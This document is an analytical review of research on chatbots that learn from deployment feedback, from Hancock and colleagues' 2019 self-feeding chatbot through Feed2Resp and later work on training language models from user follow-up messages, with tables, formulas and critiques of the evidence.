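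$$L_F=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\,u(x_i)\cdot v(m f_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,u(x_i)\cdot v(m f_j)}}$$

Here $m$ is the marker in front of every feedback answer. It distinguishes feedback from ordinary conversational messages, so the network $v$ can learn that phrases like "you could have said yes" are normal in feedback and rare elsewhere. Sreedhar and colleagues found that this difference in style is easy to detect. Their classifier recognised feedback largely by phrases such as "you should have" and "tell me".

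Suppose the context is "sure, do you like music?" and the user's answer is "we were talking about music". To rank this answer above the others in the batch, $u$ has to give the context a vector that reflects its subject, and $v$ has to give sentences about music similar vectors. The same vectors help the bot prefer a normal reply about music to one about *Star Trek*, which is what it had talked about. The example therefore teaches the model something about staying on the subject, even though the user never supplied a reply the bot could use.

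Each batch contains examples of only one task, and the researchers multiplied the loss for each task by its own factor. They chose the factors by how accurately the model replied in human-human conversations, not by how well it predicted feedback. In the best models trained only on feedback and 20,000 human-human examples, the factor was 0.5 or 0.75 for feedback and 1 for replies. With 131,000 human-human examples, the factor for feedback was 1.

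The best model had a hits@1/20 of 68.4% on feedback, compared with 46.3% on replies. Hancock and colleagues conclude that feedback is easier to predict. The printed conversations suggest that repeated words help. In seven of the 12 answers, the user repeats a content word from their own earlier message, such as "drink", "school" or "religious", and a model can often find such an answer among 20 candidates by matching words. Normal replies are less predictable because people change the subject, make jokes or answer with a question.

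This makes the 68.4% weaker evidence of conversational skill, but the task can still be useful. Many of the bot's worst replies had nothing to do with what the user had just said, and a model that learns to match subjects should make fewer of these mistakes. The training may help less if a bot already stays on the subject, which would fit Sreedhar and colleagues' finding that unedited feedback did not help a stronger chatbot.

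### Fresh feedback is slightly better

The bot collects feedback on its own mistakes. Once it is retrained on that feedback, it should make fewer of them, so more examples of the same kind should become less useful. Hancock and colleagues tested this by comparing two models, each trained on 20,000 human-human and 40,000 feedback examples. One version of the bot collected all the feedback for the first model. For the second, the researchers retrained the bot on the first 20,000 feedback examples before it collected the other 20,000.

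| Deployment examples added to 20,000 human-human examples | All 40,000 from the original bot | 20,000 from the original bot, 20,000 from the retrained bot |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback examples | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| Human-bot examples | 35.4% | 35.3% |

Retraining improved accuracy by 0.4 points for feedback and made no real difference for human-bot examples. The gain is small but not trivial. A model trained on 60,000 human-human examples reached 39.1%, and replacing a third of the training data with fresher feedback closed 17% of the 2.4-point gap to that model.

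The researchers compare this to active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label. If a model can already tell cats from dogs but confuses wolves with huskies, labeling more pictures of wolves and huskies helps it more than labeling random pictures. Users choose what to talk about with a self-feeding chatbot, but the bot chooses when to ask them for an answer, and it mostly asks where its current version has just failed. Human-bot examples come from exchanges that seemed to go well, so they don't concentrate on the bot's weaknesses and are less likely to go stale.

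The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-value of 0.027 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The researchers also retrained the bot only once, so the result depends on a single pair of collections, which may have differed in other ways. The printed conversations with the later wording all come from the retrained bot. If the original bot used the early wording in deployment, part of the 0.4 points could come from a better question.

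Hancock and colleagues expect larger gains from retraining more often, for example after every 5,000 feedback examples, and from collecting separate feedback for each model. In their main experiments, all the models learned from the same 60,000 examples, even those trained on far more human-human data than the bots whose mistakes users had corrected. But feedback on one model can still help another. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on Meta's public chatbot, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on models with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) helped improve one with 175 billion.

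### What the requests cost the user

In the first batch of deployment conversations, workers wrote ten messages per conversation and answered an average of 2.3 requests (40,000/17,250). Each request takes up at least two of the worker's messages, the one that triggered it and the answer, so nearly half of the worker's messages in an average conversation (4.6 out of ten) were either reactions to a suspected mistake or explanations of what would have been better.

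Paid workers had good reason to answer the bot's question, because they had agreed to write ten messages and the answer counted as one. Unpaid users can close the window instead, and Hancock and colleagues didn't measure how many would answer. Unpaid users' main reason to answer is goodwill, since they get no better reply in return.

BlenderBot 3's unpaid users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down next to any message. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason from a short list, and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. This avoids most false alarms, because the user has already said that the reply was bad, but it depends on users choosing to click.

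Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of these conversations. Only 31% of users ever clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and 81% of conversations contained neither. Users liked about 2% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2%. Crowdworkers rated 17% of a sample of the messages as bad, and disagreed with nearly half of the users' dislikes. By the crowdworkers' standard, users flagged only around 6% of the bad messages (roughly 29,000 out of 467,000).

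A direct question may get more feedback than a button, since the user has to write something next anyway and an answer to "what could I have said?" is as easy to type as another complaint. But neither report on BlenderBot 3 gives the share of users who answered when the bot asked. Shi and colleagues, who also worked on BlenderBot data, thought it unnatural to expect a correction after every mistake and designed their method to work when corrections are rare.

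The timing of a request also matters. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, watched 40 people use a Meta chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them. The researchers concluded that the more engaging a conversation is, the less likely users are to interrupt it to give feedback. To rate a message, users had to stop chatting and think about something else. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," and added that they wouldn't evaluate it until afterwards.

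The study's questionnaire gives this conclusion little support. Half of the participants saw a version with a simple face, which they found more engaging, and they said they were slightly more willing to give feedback than the other half (4.1 against 3.6 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). Still, the interviews suggest that a request for feedback is most disruptive when the conversation is going well. A self-feeding chatbot largely avoids this problem by asking only after a complaint, when the conversation has already broken down, but it will still interrupt a good conversation if it wrongly detects a complaint. Participants liked having a button for a new topic, which would at least let the user decide whether to change the subject.

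### Where to set the threshold

The satisfaction threshold determines how often the bot asks for feedback. Raising it produces more feedback examples and catches more bad replies, but it also causes more false alarms and leaves fewer human-bot examples. Hancock and colleagues used 0.5 and don't report results for other values.

A simple calculation shows what 0.5 implies. Suppose that asking after a bad reply has a benefit $B$, after subtracting the user's trouble, and that asking after a good reply has a cost $C$. If the score $\hat{s}$ is the probability that the user is satisfied, asking is worthwhile when $(1-\hat{s})B>\hat{s}C$, which means

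$$\hat{s}<\frac{B}{B+C}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right if a false alarm does as much harm ($C$) as a justified request does good ($B$). If the harm is four times the good, the threshold should be 0.2. When workers are paid to chat, $C$ is close to zero because they stay regardless, so a high threshold makes sense. With unpaid users who may leave, $C$ could be much larger than $B$.

However, with a single threshold, a developer can't make the bot ask users for feedback less often without also changing which messages it stores as human-bot examples. If the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the bot no longer asks for feedback after a message that scores 0.3, but it stores that message as an example even though it is probably a complaint. Hancock and colleagues suggest two separate thresholds, which would avoid this. The system would discard the doubtful messages that score between them, but this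 loss matters little when conversations are plentiful.

The best threshold for asking also depends on how much the model still learns from an answer. In the 2019 experiments, 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 human-bot examples, which is a reason to ask often. If feedback becomes less useful as the bot improves, $B$ shrinks and the threshold should fall too.

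## Gains over training on fixed conversations alone

To measure how much the collected examples add, Hancock and colleagues trained the retrieval model on 32 different mixtures of data. They took four amounts of human-human data, from 20,000 examples to the full 131,438, and added up to 60,000 human-bot examples, up to 60,000 feedback examples, or 60,000 of each. They trained each mixture 20 times and averaged the hits@1/20. These are most of the results:

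| Added to the human-human examples | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| 20,000 human-bot | 32.7% | 37.5% | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| 60,000 human-bot | 35.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 feedback | 35.0% | 38.9% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| 60,000 feedback | 37.8% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| 60,000 of each | 39.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |
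| Gain from 60,000 of each | 9.4 points | 5.8 points | 4.2 points | 1.6 points |

With 20,000 human-human examples, adding the deployment data improved accuracy by almost a third. With all 131,000, it improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or about 106 more hits in a test of 6,634 contexts.

The researchers used this test set only for their final numbers, so they can't have tuned the model to it. The gains are also too large to come from differences between training runs. Single runs of the same mixture had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, so the standard error of a 20-run average is less than 0.2 points. But all the runs used the same test contexts, so these figures don't measure how much the gain would vary with other conversations.

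In the three right-hand columns, the gain from using both kinds of example is within 0.3 points of the sum of their separate gains. In the first column, the gain from using both is 9.4 points, while the separate gains sum to 12.6. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the two kinds provide complementary information, even though they come from the same conversations.

However, the model with 60,000 examples of each kind had twice as many deployment examples as the models with only one kind. A fairer comparison would use 120,000 examples of a single kind. That many human-bot examples would probably not have matched the model with both, because their benefit was already levelling off. That many feedback examples might have come close. In the first column, three successive batches of 20,000 feedback examples added 4.7, 1.7 and 1.1 points, and the model with 60,000 was only 1.9 points behind the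 model with both.

### Why the gain shrinks

The gain from deployment data shrinks mainly because extra data of any kind helps less when the model already has plenty. Doubling the human-human examples from 20,000 to 40,000 raised accuracy by 5.9 points, and each further doubling added about 5 points. But each doubling requires as many new examples as the training set already contains, so the same number of new examples helps less when added to 131,000 than to 20,000.

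A better way to compare the columns is to ask how many human-human examples would have produced the same accuracy. The models with 60,000 and 131,000 human-human examples scored 39.1% and 44.7%, which is 4.95 points per doubling. If accuracy follows this trend, the number of human-human examples needed for an accuracy of $a$ percent is about

$$N(a)=60{,}000\cdot 2^{(a-39.1)/4.95}$$

By this estimate, a model trained only on human-human examples would need about 65,000 of them to reach 39.7%. The model that reached 39.7% had 20,000, so its 120,000 deployment examples helped about as much as 45,000 more human-human examples would have.

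| Human-human examples used | Accuracy with deployment data | Human-human examples needed for the same accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 39.7% | 65,000 | 45,000 |
| 40,000 | 42.0% | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| 60,000 | 43.3% | 108,000 | 48,000 |
| 131,000 | 46.3% | 164,000 | 33,000 |

By this measure, the deployment data were about as valuable with 60,000 human-human examples as with 20,000. The last row is less certain because it extends the trend beyond the available data. The first row hardly depends on the formula, because the model trained on 20,000 human-human examples and 120,000 deployment examples (39.7%) did slightly better than the one trained on 60,000 human-human examples (39.1%).

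The deployment data may have been less useful to the strongest model because all of it came from conversations with bots trained on 20,000 human-human examples. A model trained on 131,000 presumably makes fewer of the mistakes that users corrected in those conversations. Only the first column resembles a real deployment, in which a bot learns from its own conversations.

### What an example is worth, and what it costs

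Adding 20,000 examples to 20,000 human-human ones raised accuracy by 5.9 points if the new examples were also human-human, 4.7 points if they were feedback, and 2.4 points if they were human-bot. Starting from 40,000 human-human examples, the gains were 2.9, 2.7 and 1.3 points, in the same order. Feedback was almost as useful as ordinary human conversation, although nearly half of the feedback answers would not have made sense as replies.

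Hancock and colleagues estimate that 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 human-bot examples. In the table, feedback was slightly ahead in three of the four columns. The three-to-one ratio depends on the amounts compared, because human-bot examples stop helping sooner. In the last column, 20,000 human-bot examples did as well as 20,000 feedback examples, and increasing them to 60,000 lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 45.0%.

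A likelier reason than the model's size is that the contexts of human-bot examples contain the bot's own odd messages. With 60,000 of these examples, nearly a third of the training data in the last column came from conversations with a weak bot, while the test contained no such conversations. The model was probably not too small to learn more, since extra human-human examples were still improving it.

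If 120,000 deployment examples replace about 45,000 human-human ones, they save money only if each costs less than about 38% as much as a human-human example. Paid workers can't provide them that cheaply, so the method makes economic sense only if users chat without being paid. Workers wrote about 256,000 of the 513,000 messages in the deployment logs, and these produced roughly 195,000 examples, or three for every four messages. In conversations between two workers, nearly every message can serve as an example. At the same pay per message, a deployment example would therefore cost more than a human-human one and improve the model less.

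Shuster and colleagues' fantasy game had such users. Reaching 80.63% accuracy on conversations from the game cost over eight times as much with crowdsourced messages as with players' messages. All the player data together gave 85.95%, while spending the same money on crowdsourcing would have given only about 77.5%.

### A harder test and an older one

To come closer to live conversation, Hancock and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 candidates. In this table, "with" means with 60,000 examples of each kind:

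| Human-human examples | True reply ranked first, without | With | True reply in the top 100, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 25.0% |
| 40,000 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| 60,000 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 24.0% | 28.8% |
| 131,000 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% |

The pattern is the same as with 20 candidates. The deployment data helped at every size, and 20,000 human-human examples with deployment data again did better than 60,000 without. At the largest size, though, adding deployment data led the model to rank the correct response first in only three more of every 1,000 contexts. The researchers call the margins in this test significant but don't report standard deviations for it.

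The first-place percentages are low partly because other acceptable replies count as misses. The top-100 figures are less affected by this, but they matter less to the user, who sees only the bot's first choice.

The researchers also tested their models on the original PersonaChat test set, which allows a comparison with earlier work. The model without deployment data scored 49.6%, and the self-feeding version scored 51.7%. This 2.1-point gain shows that the 1.6-point gain in the main test wasn't peculiar to one set of conversations. The best earlier model without access to the profiles had scored 34.9%, so the new Transformer model and training setup improved accuracy by 14.7 points, seven times as much as learning from deployment.

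Hancock and colleagues point out that at this level, one point corresponds to tens of thousands of additional human-human examples. The trend of about 5 points per doubling gives a similar estimate: starting from 131,000 examples, gaining another point would take roughly 20,000 more.

Anyone who retrains the model from the public files will get somewhat different scores. ParlAI offers a validation file of 2,000 examples and a test file of 5,801, which together match the size of the paper's validation set (7,801), so the hidden test set doesn't seem to be in the release.

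### Testing a bot on conversations between people

The test conversations were between two people, but a deployed bot has to continue conversations that include its own earlier messages. Dinan and colleagues named this as a weakness of hits@1/20, which uses only contexts written by people and so doesn't test how a model's reply affects what it has to respond to next.

This may make the human-bot examples look less useful than they are, because they show how people respond to the bot's messages and the test can't measure whether the model has learned that. In the fantasy game, a model trained only on players' messages scored 82.32% on the crowdsourced validation set, while a model trained on half as many crowdsourced messages scored 87.12% on the crowdsourced test set. The scores come from different evaluation sets and perhaps slightly different models, but the gap suggests that player messages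 are less useful than crowdsourced ones when the test is crowdsourced. Player messages were more useful when the test used conversations from the game.

The equivalence between 120,000 deployment examples and about 45,000 human-human ones therefore applies to predicting what people say to each other. The same deployment examples might have equaled a larger number of human-human ones if the test had used conversations with the bot.

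### No ratings from live conversations

Hancock and colleagues didn't ask people to chat with the retrained models and rate them, so it is unknown whether users would have noticed the improvement. In the ConvAI2 competition, paid workers gave the bot with the best hits@1/20 an average of 2.68 out of 4, compared with 3.11 for the winner. A common complaint about the bot with the best hits@1/20 was that it asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a question word, while people did so 12 times. Hits@1/20 doesn't measure this habit because it scores each reply separately.

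The published totals allow a rough comparison of the original bot with the retrained one used after the first 40,000 feedback examples. The original bot asked for feedback about 2.3 times per conversation. If later conversations were equally long, the retrained bot collected 21,257 feedback examples over about 8,400 conversations, or about 2.5 per conversation. Retraining on 20,000 feedback examples had raised hits@1/20 from 30.3% to 35.0%, yet the bot apparently asked for feedback just as often. The comparison is only suggestive, since the workers and the wording of the request may have changed, and some requests were false alarms.

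Three years later, Weston and a new group of colleagues ran a proper live test with different chatbots (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022, *Learning New Skills after Deployment*). Paid workers asked chatbots that could search the internet for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. After each reply, the workers marked whether it was satisfactory and, if not, wrote what was wrong with it. The researchers then trained the chatbots to predict these comments, using special markers as in the 2019 system, and had workers talk to the new versions.

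| Training | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |

Predicting comments improved both bots in live conversation, which supports the 2019 approach. The gains are modest, and Xu and colleagues mark SeeKeR's other gains as statistically significant, but not its gain from comments. The better replies helped more than the comments did. The 2019 feedback mixed the two, since about half of the users wrote something the bot could have said word for word. However, the workers marked bad replies themselves, so this experiment didn't test whether a bot can detect them from the user's next message. The workers were also paid, and the researchers warn that asking unpaid users for detailed feedback might drive them away.

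### How much the satisfaction classifier contributes

In the 2019 experiment, every feedback example came from a bot that used the satisfaction classifier to decide when to ask for feedback. No comparison bot asked at random, after every reply, or when it was unsure what to say. The classifier detected bad replies far better than the uncertainty rules did, but nobody measured whether this produced better training data.

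Better detection may matter less than one would expect, because a user's answer to "what could I have said" is usable even if the bot's reply was fine. A bot that asked at random might also collect useful examples, though it would annoy more users. The only evidence that the classifier improves the training data comes from small effects. Filtering complaints out of the human-bot examples added 0.6 to 1.2 points, and fresh feedback on the bot's current mistakes added 0.4.

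A later experiment had a control for a related question, whether the content of the user's feedback matters. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used real conversations with ChatGPT, but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They looked for messages in which users asked again and gave some feedback. Llama rewrote the unsatisfactory replies using this feedback, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new versions to the old. In the control, Llama wrote a new reply without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt. An automated judge then compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones:

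| Training | Comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New replies written without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Replies rewritten with the feedback | 52.0% |

About 70% of the improvement (13.8 of 19.5 points) needed no information from the feedback. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like the result of learning from users. The remaining 5.7 points may come partly from seeing the earlier reply. The control also doesn't show how much detecting dissatisfaction contributes, because both versions seem to use the same exchanges.

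Jin and colleagues also found that without a second model to filter out poor rewrites, the gain fell from about 23 points to 2.5. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues kept all their feedback and didn't test whether removing the worst answers would help. The two cases differ somewhat, because Jin's poor rewrites came from a language model, while Hancock's feedback came from people.

A satisfaction classifier may not be necessary at all with a capable language model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on follow-up messages. Their method compares how likely the model finds each word of a reply with and without the user's next message in the prompt. For the $i$-th word (strictly, a token, which can be part of a word) of a reply $y$ in a context $x$ with the follow-up message $o$, the training signal is

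$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that word. Suppose a user wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the bot adds an explanation after "yes", and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, about −1.8, and training makes that word less likely. If the user's message is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities should hardly change and the model learns little from it.

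Training on about 14,000 conversations raised the scores of all four tested models on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. One model scored 1.2 points lower on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. The conversations came from a curated collection, so some selection had already taken place. The method also requires the model to infer from a complaint what it should have written, which the tiny 2019 model could hardly have done.

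### Reasons to expect larger gains

Hancock and colleagues expected deployment to help more in practice than in their experiment. Most dialogue tasks have far fewer than 131,000 fixed examples, and their main table shows large gains when there are few fixed examples. The argument is good when applied to small models trained from scratch, like theirs.

They also imagined a bot that collects at least 100 times as many deployment examples as it has fixed ones. The ratio in the experiment was at most six to one, but the results give little reason to think that more examples alone would help much. With 131,000 human-human examples, tripling the feedback from 20,000 to 60,000 added 0.4 points. If every further tripling did the same, 13 million feedback examples would add only about 2 points.

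Their suggestion to retrain more often and collect separate feedback for each model is more promising. Xu and colleagues tried one more round with their best version of SeeKeR, training it on conversations with the improved bots. Its word overlap with the reference replies rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones. The second batch had nearly twice as many conversations as the first, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data.

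## Whether the feedback still helps a stronger chatbot

The strongest model in the 2019 experiment gained the least from feedback, with 60,000 examples raising its hits@1/20 from 44.7% to 45.8%. Even that model was weak by later standards. In 2020, Sreedhar and colleagues took the feedback that Hancock and colleagues had released and tested it on two retrieval chatbots: the BiEncoder, which closely resembles the original, and the far stronger PolyEncoder. Both also learned from the full set of 131,438 human-human examples, without the profiles.

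| Added to the human-human examples | BiEncoder | PolyEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.49% (0.49) | 69.94% (0.37) |
| Raw feedback | 49.97% (1.30) | 68.48% (0.64) |

The percentages are averages over three training runs. The numbers in brackets show the spread between runs, presumably as a standard deviation.

Sreedhar and colleagues describe the BiEncoder result as a replication of the 2019 finding, but the gain of 0.48 points is well within the spread. Its standard error is about

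$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49^2+1.30^2}{3}}\approx 0.80$$

Three runs are too few to tell whether the true effect is zero or the 1.1 points that Hancock and colleagues found.

The replication also leaves out the human-bot examples and the satisfaction classifier, and it covers only the setting with the most human-human data, where feedback had helped least. The test set seems to be different too, since the BiEncoder scores 49.49% without feedback, which is close to the 2019 model's 49.6% on the original PersonaChat test and well above its 44.7% on the newer one.

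The PolyEncoder lost 1.46 points, about 3.4 standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Its validation score also fell, from 73.35% to 72.63%.

### One vector or several

The BiEncoder, like the 2019 model, represents the whole context as a single vector. If someone writes "I have two dogs. What do you do for work?", that vector has to represent both the dogs and the question about work. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, gave the context several vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and let each candidate determine how to mix them:

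$$s(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x)\Big)\cdot v(y),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{c_i(x)\cdot v(y)}}{\sum_j e^{c_j(x)\cdot v(y)}}$$

Suppose the vector for the dogs is (1, 0) and the vector for the question about work is (0, 1). A candidate about teaching has the vector (0, 3), and a bland remark has (1.5, 1.5). A BiEncoder that blends the context into (0.5, 0.5) scores both candidates 1.5. For the candidate about teaching, the PolyEncoder puts 95% of the weight on the question about work and gives a score of 2.9, while the bland remark still scores 1.5.

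Besides its extra vectors, the PolyEncoder has 12 layers and 256 million parameters, while the BiEncoder has two layers and 23 million. Humeau and colleagues also pretrained their models on Reddit conversations. Sreedhar and colleagues don't mention whether they started from one of those pretrained models, but doing so would help explain the 20-point lead.

### Why raw feedback might hurt

A strong model already stays mostly on topic, so it gains less from feedback. But it still has to learn from answers that nobody would give in a normal conversation.

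The contexts also differ in length, averaging 13 words in the feedback data and 79 in the human-human data. With feedback added, almost a third of the training examples came from these short exchanges, and the test contained none of them.

Sreedhar and colleagues may also have made the problem worse. They describe the feedback only as additional training samples and don't mention a marker to distinguish it from normal replies, like the one used in 2019.

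Two later experiments with BlenderBot 2, which composes its own replies, suggest that it matters whether users' comments are marked as feedback. Xu and colleagues marked the comments with special tokens and trained the bot to predict them, and its word overlap with human-written replies rose from 14.7 to 15.6. Shi and colleagues, who don't mention using a marker, trained the same bot on comments from a fifth of the data, and the overlap fell to 12.6. The experiments also used different amounts of data, so they don't show whether marking the comments caused the difference.

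### Rewriting feedback as normal replies

Sreedhar and colleagues' remedy, Feed2Resp, rewrites each feedback answer as a reply the bot could have given. Nobody had written pairs of feedback answers and correct replies to train it on, so the researchers used two unpaired collections, the 60,000 feedback answers and 60,000 ordinary replies from PersonaChat.

A generator and a discriminator train against each other. The generator rewrites feedback in the style of a normal reply, or the reverse, and the discriminator learns to distinguish feedback from normal replies. The generator is BART, a language model with 406 million parameters that had already learned to restore damaged text and then to summarise news articles. The discriminator is a much smaller Transformer.

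Let $f$ be a feedback answer in the context $x$, and let $\hat r$ be the generator's rewrite of it as a reply. The generator has three training objectives:

$$L_{\text{self}}=-\log p_G(f\mid x,f,\text{feedback})$$

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=-\log p_G(f\mid x,\hat r,\text{feedback})$$

$$L_{\text{style}}=-\log p_D(\text{reply}\mid x,\hat r)$$

Here $p_G$ is the generator's probability for a text and $p_D$ is the discriminator's probability for a style. The self-reconstruction objective trains the generator to return a text unchanged when the requested style is the one the text already has. The cycle consistency objective trains it to turn its rewrite back into the original feedback, which it can do only if the rewrite preserves the meaning. The style modification objective trains it to produce rewrites that the discriminator classifies as normal replies. The same objectives apply in reverse when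 the generator turns normal replies into feedback.

Without the style objective, the generator could satisfy the other two perfectly by copying every text. Removing the cycle objective instead would let it answer everything with "i like pizza", which sounds like a normal reply but loses what the user wrote.

In one example, the bot asks about the user's favourite food, and the user answers "pizza. what is yours?" The feedback is "you could have spoken about your favorite food", which Feed2Resp turns into "my favorite food is pasta." The rewrite drops "you could have", a phrase the discriminator uses to recognise feedback, and keeps "favorite food", which makes the original feedback easier to recover. The generator added "pasta", since the feedback gave only the topic.

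### The results, and the failure of simple rules

Sreedhar and colleagues also tried six hand-written rules that delete phrases such as "you should have" and change "your" to "my". These are the scores with each kind of edited feedback, and the change from training without feedback:

| Added to the human-human examples | BiEncoder | Change | PolyEncoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback edited by rules | 49.85% | +0.36 | 68.83% | −1.11 |
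| Feedback rewritten by Feed2Resp | 51.32% | +1.83 | 75.96% | +6.02 |

Feed2Resp improved both chatbots by much more than the spread between runs. The rules made no clear difference to the BiEncoder and made the PolyEncoder worse than it was with no feedback.

The rules are crude, however. They turn "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" into "what my favorite breakfast food is", which is no better as a reply. One pattern is `if|whether|not`. If the researchers deleted every match, as the printed pattern implies, "i do not like fish" became "i do like fish" and "my wife" became "my we". Such rules could damage the 53% of answers that the bot could have used word for word, so their failure is weak evidence against simple methods. Sreedhar and colleagues didn't try keeping only the usable answers, which might have worked better.

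Feed2Resp made plenty of mistakes too. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 rewrites:

| What the generator did | Share | Correct | Feedback | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a hint as a reply | 18.5% | 81% | "tell me about your favorite show" | "I love watching TV shows and sitcoms like friends" |
| Removed extra words | 40% | 68.7% | "you could've said, yes the sugar cinnamon kind is my favorite" | "yes the sugar cinnamon kind is my favorite" |
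| Copied or paraphrased | 41.5% | 74.6% | "the temperature is hot" | "the weather is hot" |

Removing words had the lowest accuracy of these tasks, although it looks like the easiest. The errors came from answers that needed several cuts. For example, the generator shortened "You should reply with either yes or no" to "yes or no" instead of choosing one.

Overall, about 147 of the 200 rewrites were correct. At that rate, nearly 16,000 of the 60,000 new training examples were faulty, but the PolyEncoder still improved by six points.

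### How much of the gain came from BART

The PolyEncoder's gain is surprisingly large. Its errors fell by 20% after a 46% increase in training data, while the BiEncoder's fell by less than 4%. By the 2019 trend of about 5 points per doubling, 60,000 more human-human examples would have given a model like the BiEncoder about 2.7 points, so the BiEncoder's 1.83-point gain from rewritten feedback is plausible. Sreedhar and colleagues did not train the PolyEncoder on different amounts of human-human data, so there is no similar estimate to compare with its six-point gain.

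Some of the gain may have come from BART, which is larger than either chatbot and had learned from far more text. A chatbot that trains on BART's sentences learns from BART as well as from the user, because BART often added details that the user hadn't supplied. For example, it changed "Yes i like chinese" to "yes i like chinese noodles and dumplings", and it added a mention of jogging to "yes, i do exercise".

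BART's earlier training shows most clearly in one of the failures. A user asked who the Greek goddess of love was and later gave the answer as "venus" (her Roman name). Feed2Resp wrote that Venus was a very good player who had played with the likes of Jürgen Klinsmann, a German footballer. This looks like a leftover from the news articles that BART had learned to summarise.

Sreedhar and colleagues did not isolate BART's contribution. They compared no feedback, raw feedback, rule-edited feedback and Feed2Resp, so every setting with BART also used the users' feedback. They did not test a BART model that writes a reply from the context alone. If the PolyEncoder also reached 76% with those replies, the users' feedback would have added nothing. They also never removed any of the three training objectives, so it is unclear whether training against the discriminator was necessary.

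### Chatbots that compose their replies

Both satisfaction signals and corrections also helped chatbots that write their own sentences. In live tests by Xu and colleagues, training on only users' good-or-bad labels raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 37.8% for BlenderBot 2 and from 49.3% to 55.5% for the stronger SeeKeR. SeeKeR reached only 52.2% when trained on better replies written by workers. The method for learning from labels, DIRECTOR, adds a second output to the chatbot that estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a good reply. As in Feed2Resp, Shi and colleagues used a model to turn complaints into corrected replies, but they trained it on real corrections. Training BlenderBot 2 on the corrected replies raised its share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%, and to 45.5% with DIRECTOR. They also ran a version of the control that Sreedhar and colleagues lacked.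 The correcting model's word overlap with human-written corrections was 20.2 with the complaint and 18.4 without it, so the complaint added some information, although the model could write fairly similar corrections without it.

### Large language models

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the idea on two language models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral. They looked for conversations in which a user reacted negatively to a reply, and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, read the request, the reply and the reaction and write a better reply. They then trained Vicuna and Mistral to give this new reply to the original request. For comparison, they also trained them on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote, without any feedback, to requests from random conversations.

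The conversations came from LMSYS, where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, where they used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks, MT-Bench, with 80 short questions, and 500 longer requests from WildBench:

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, feedback | WildBench, random | WildBench, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
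| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

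*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues' method would train the model to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model check feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as relevant to other people asking the same question.

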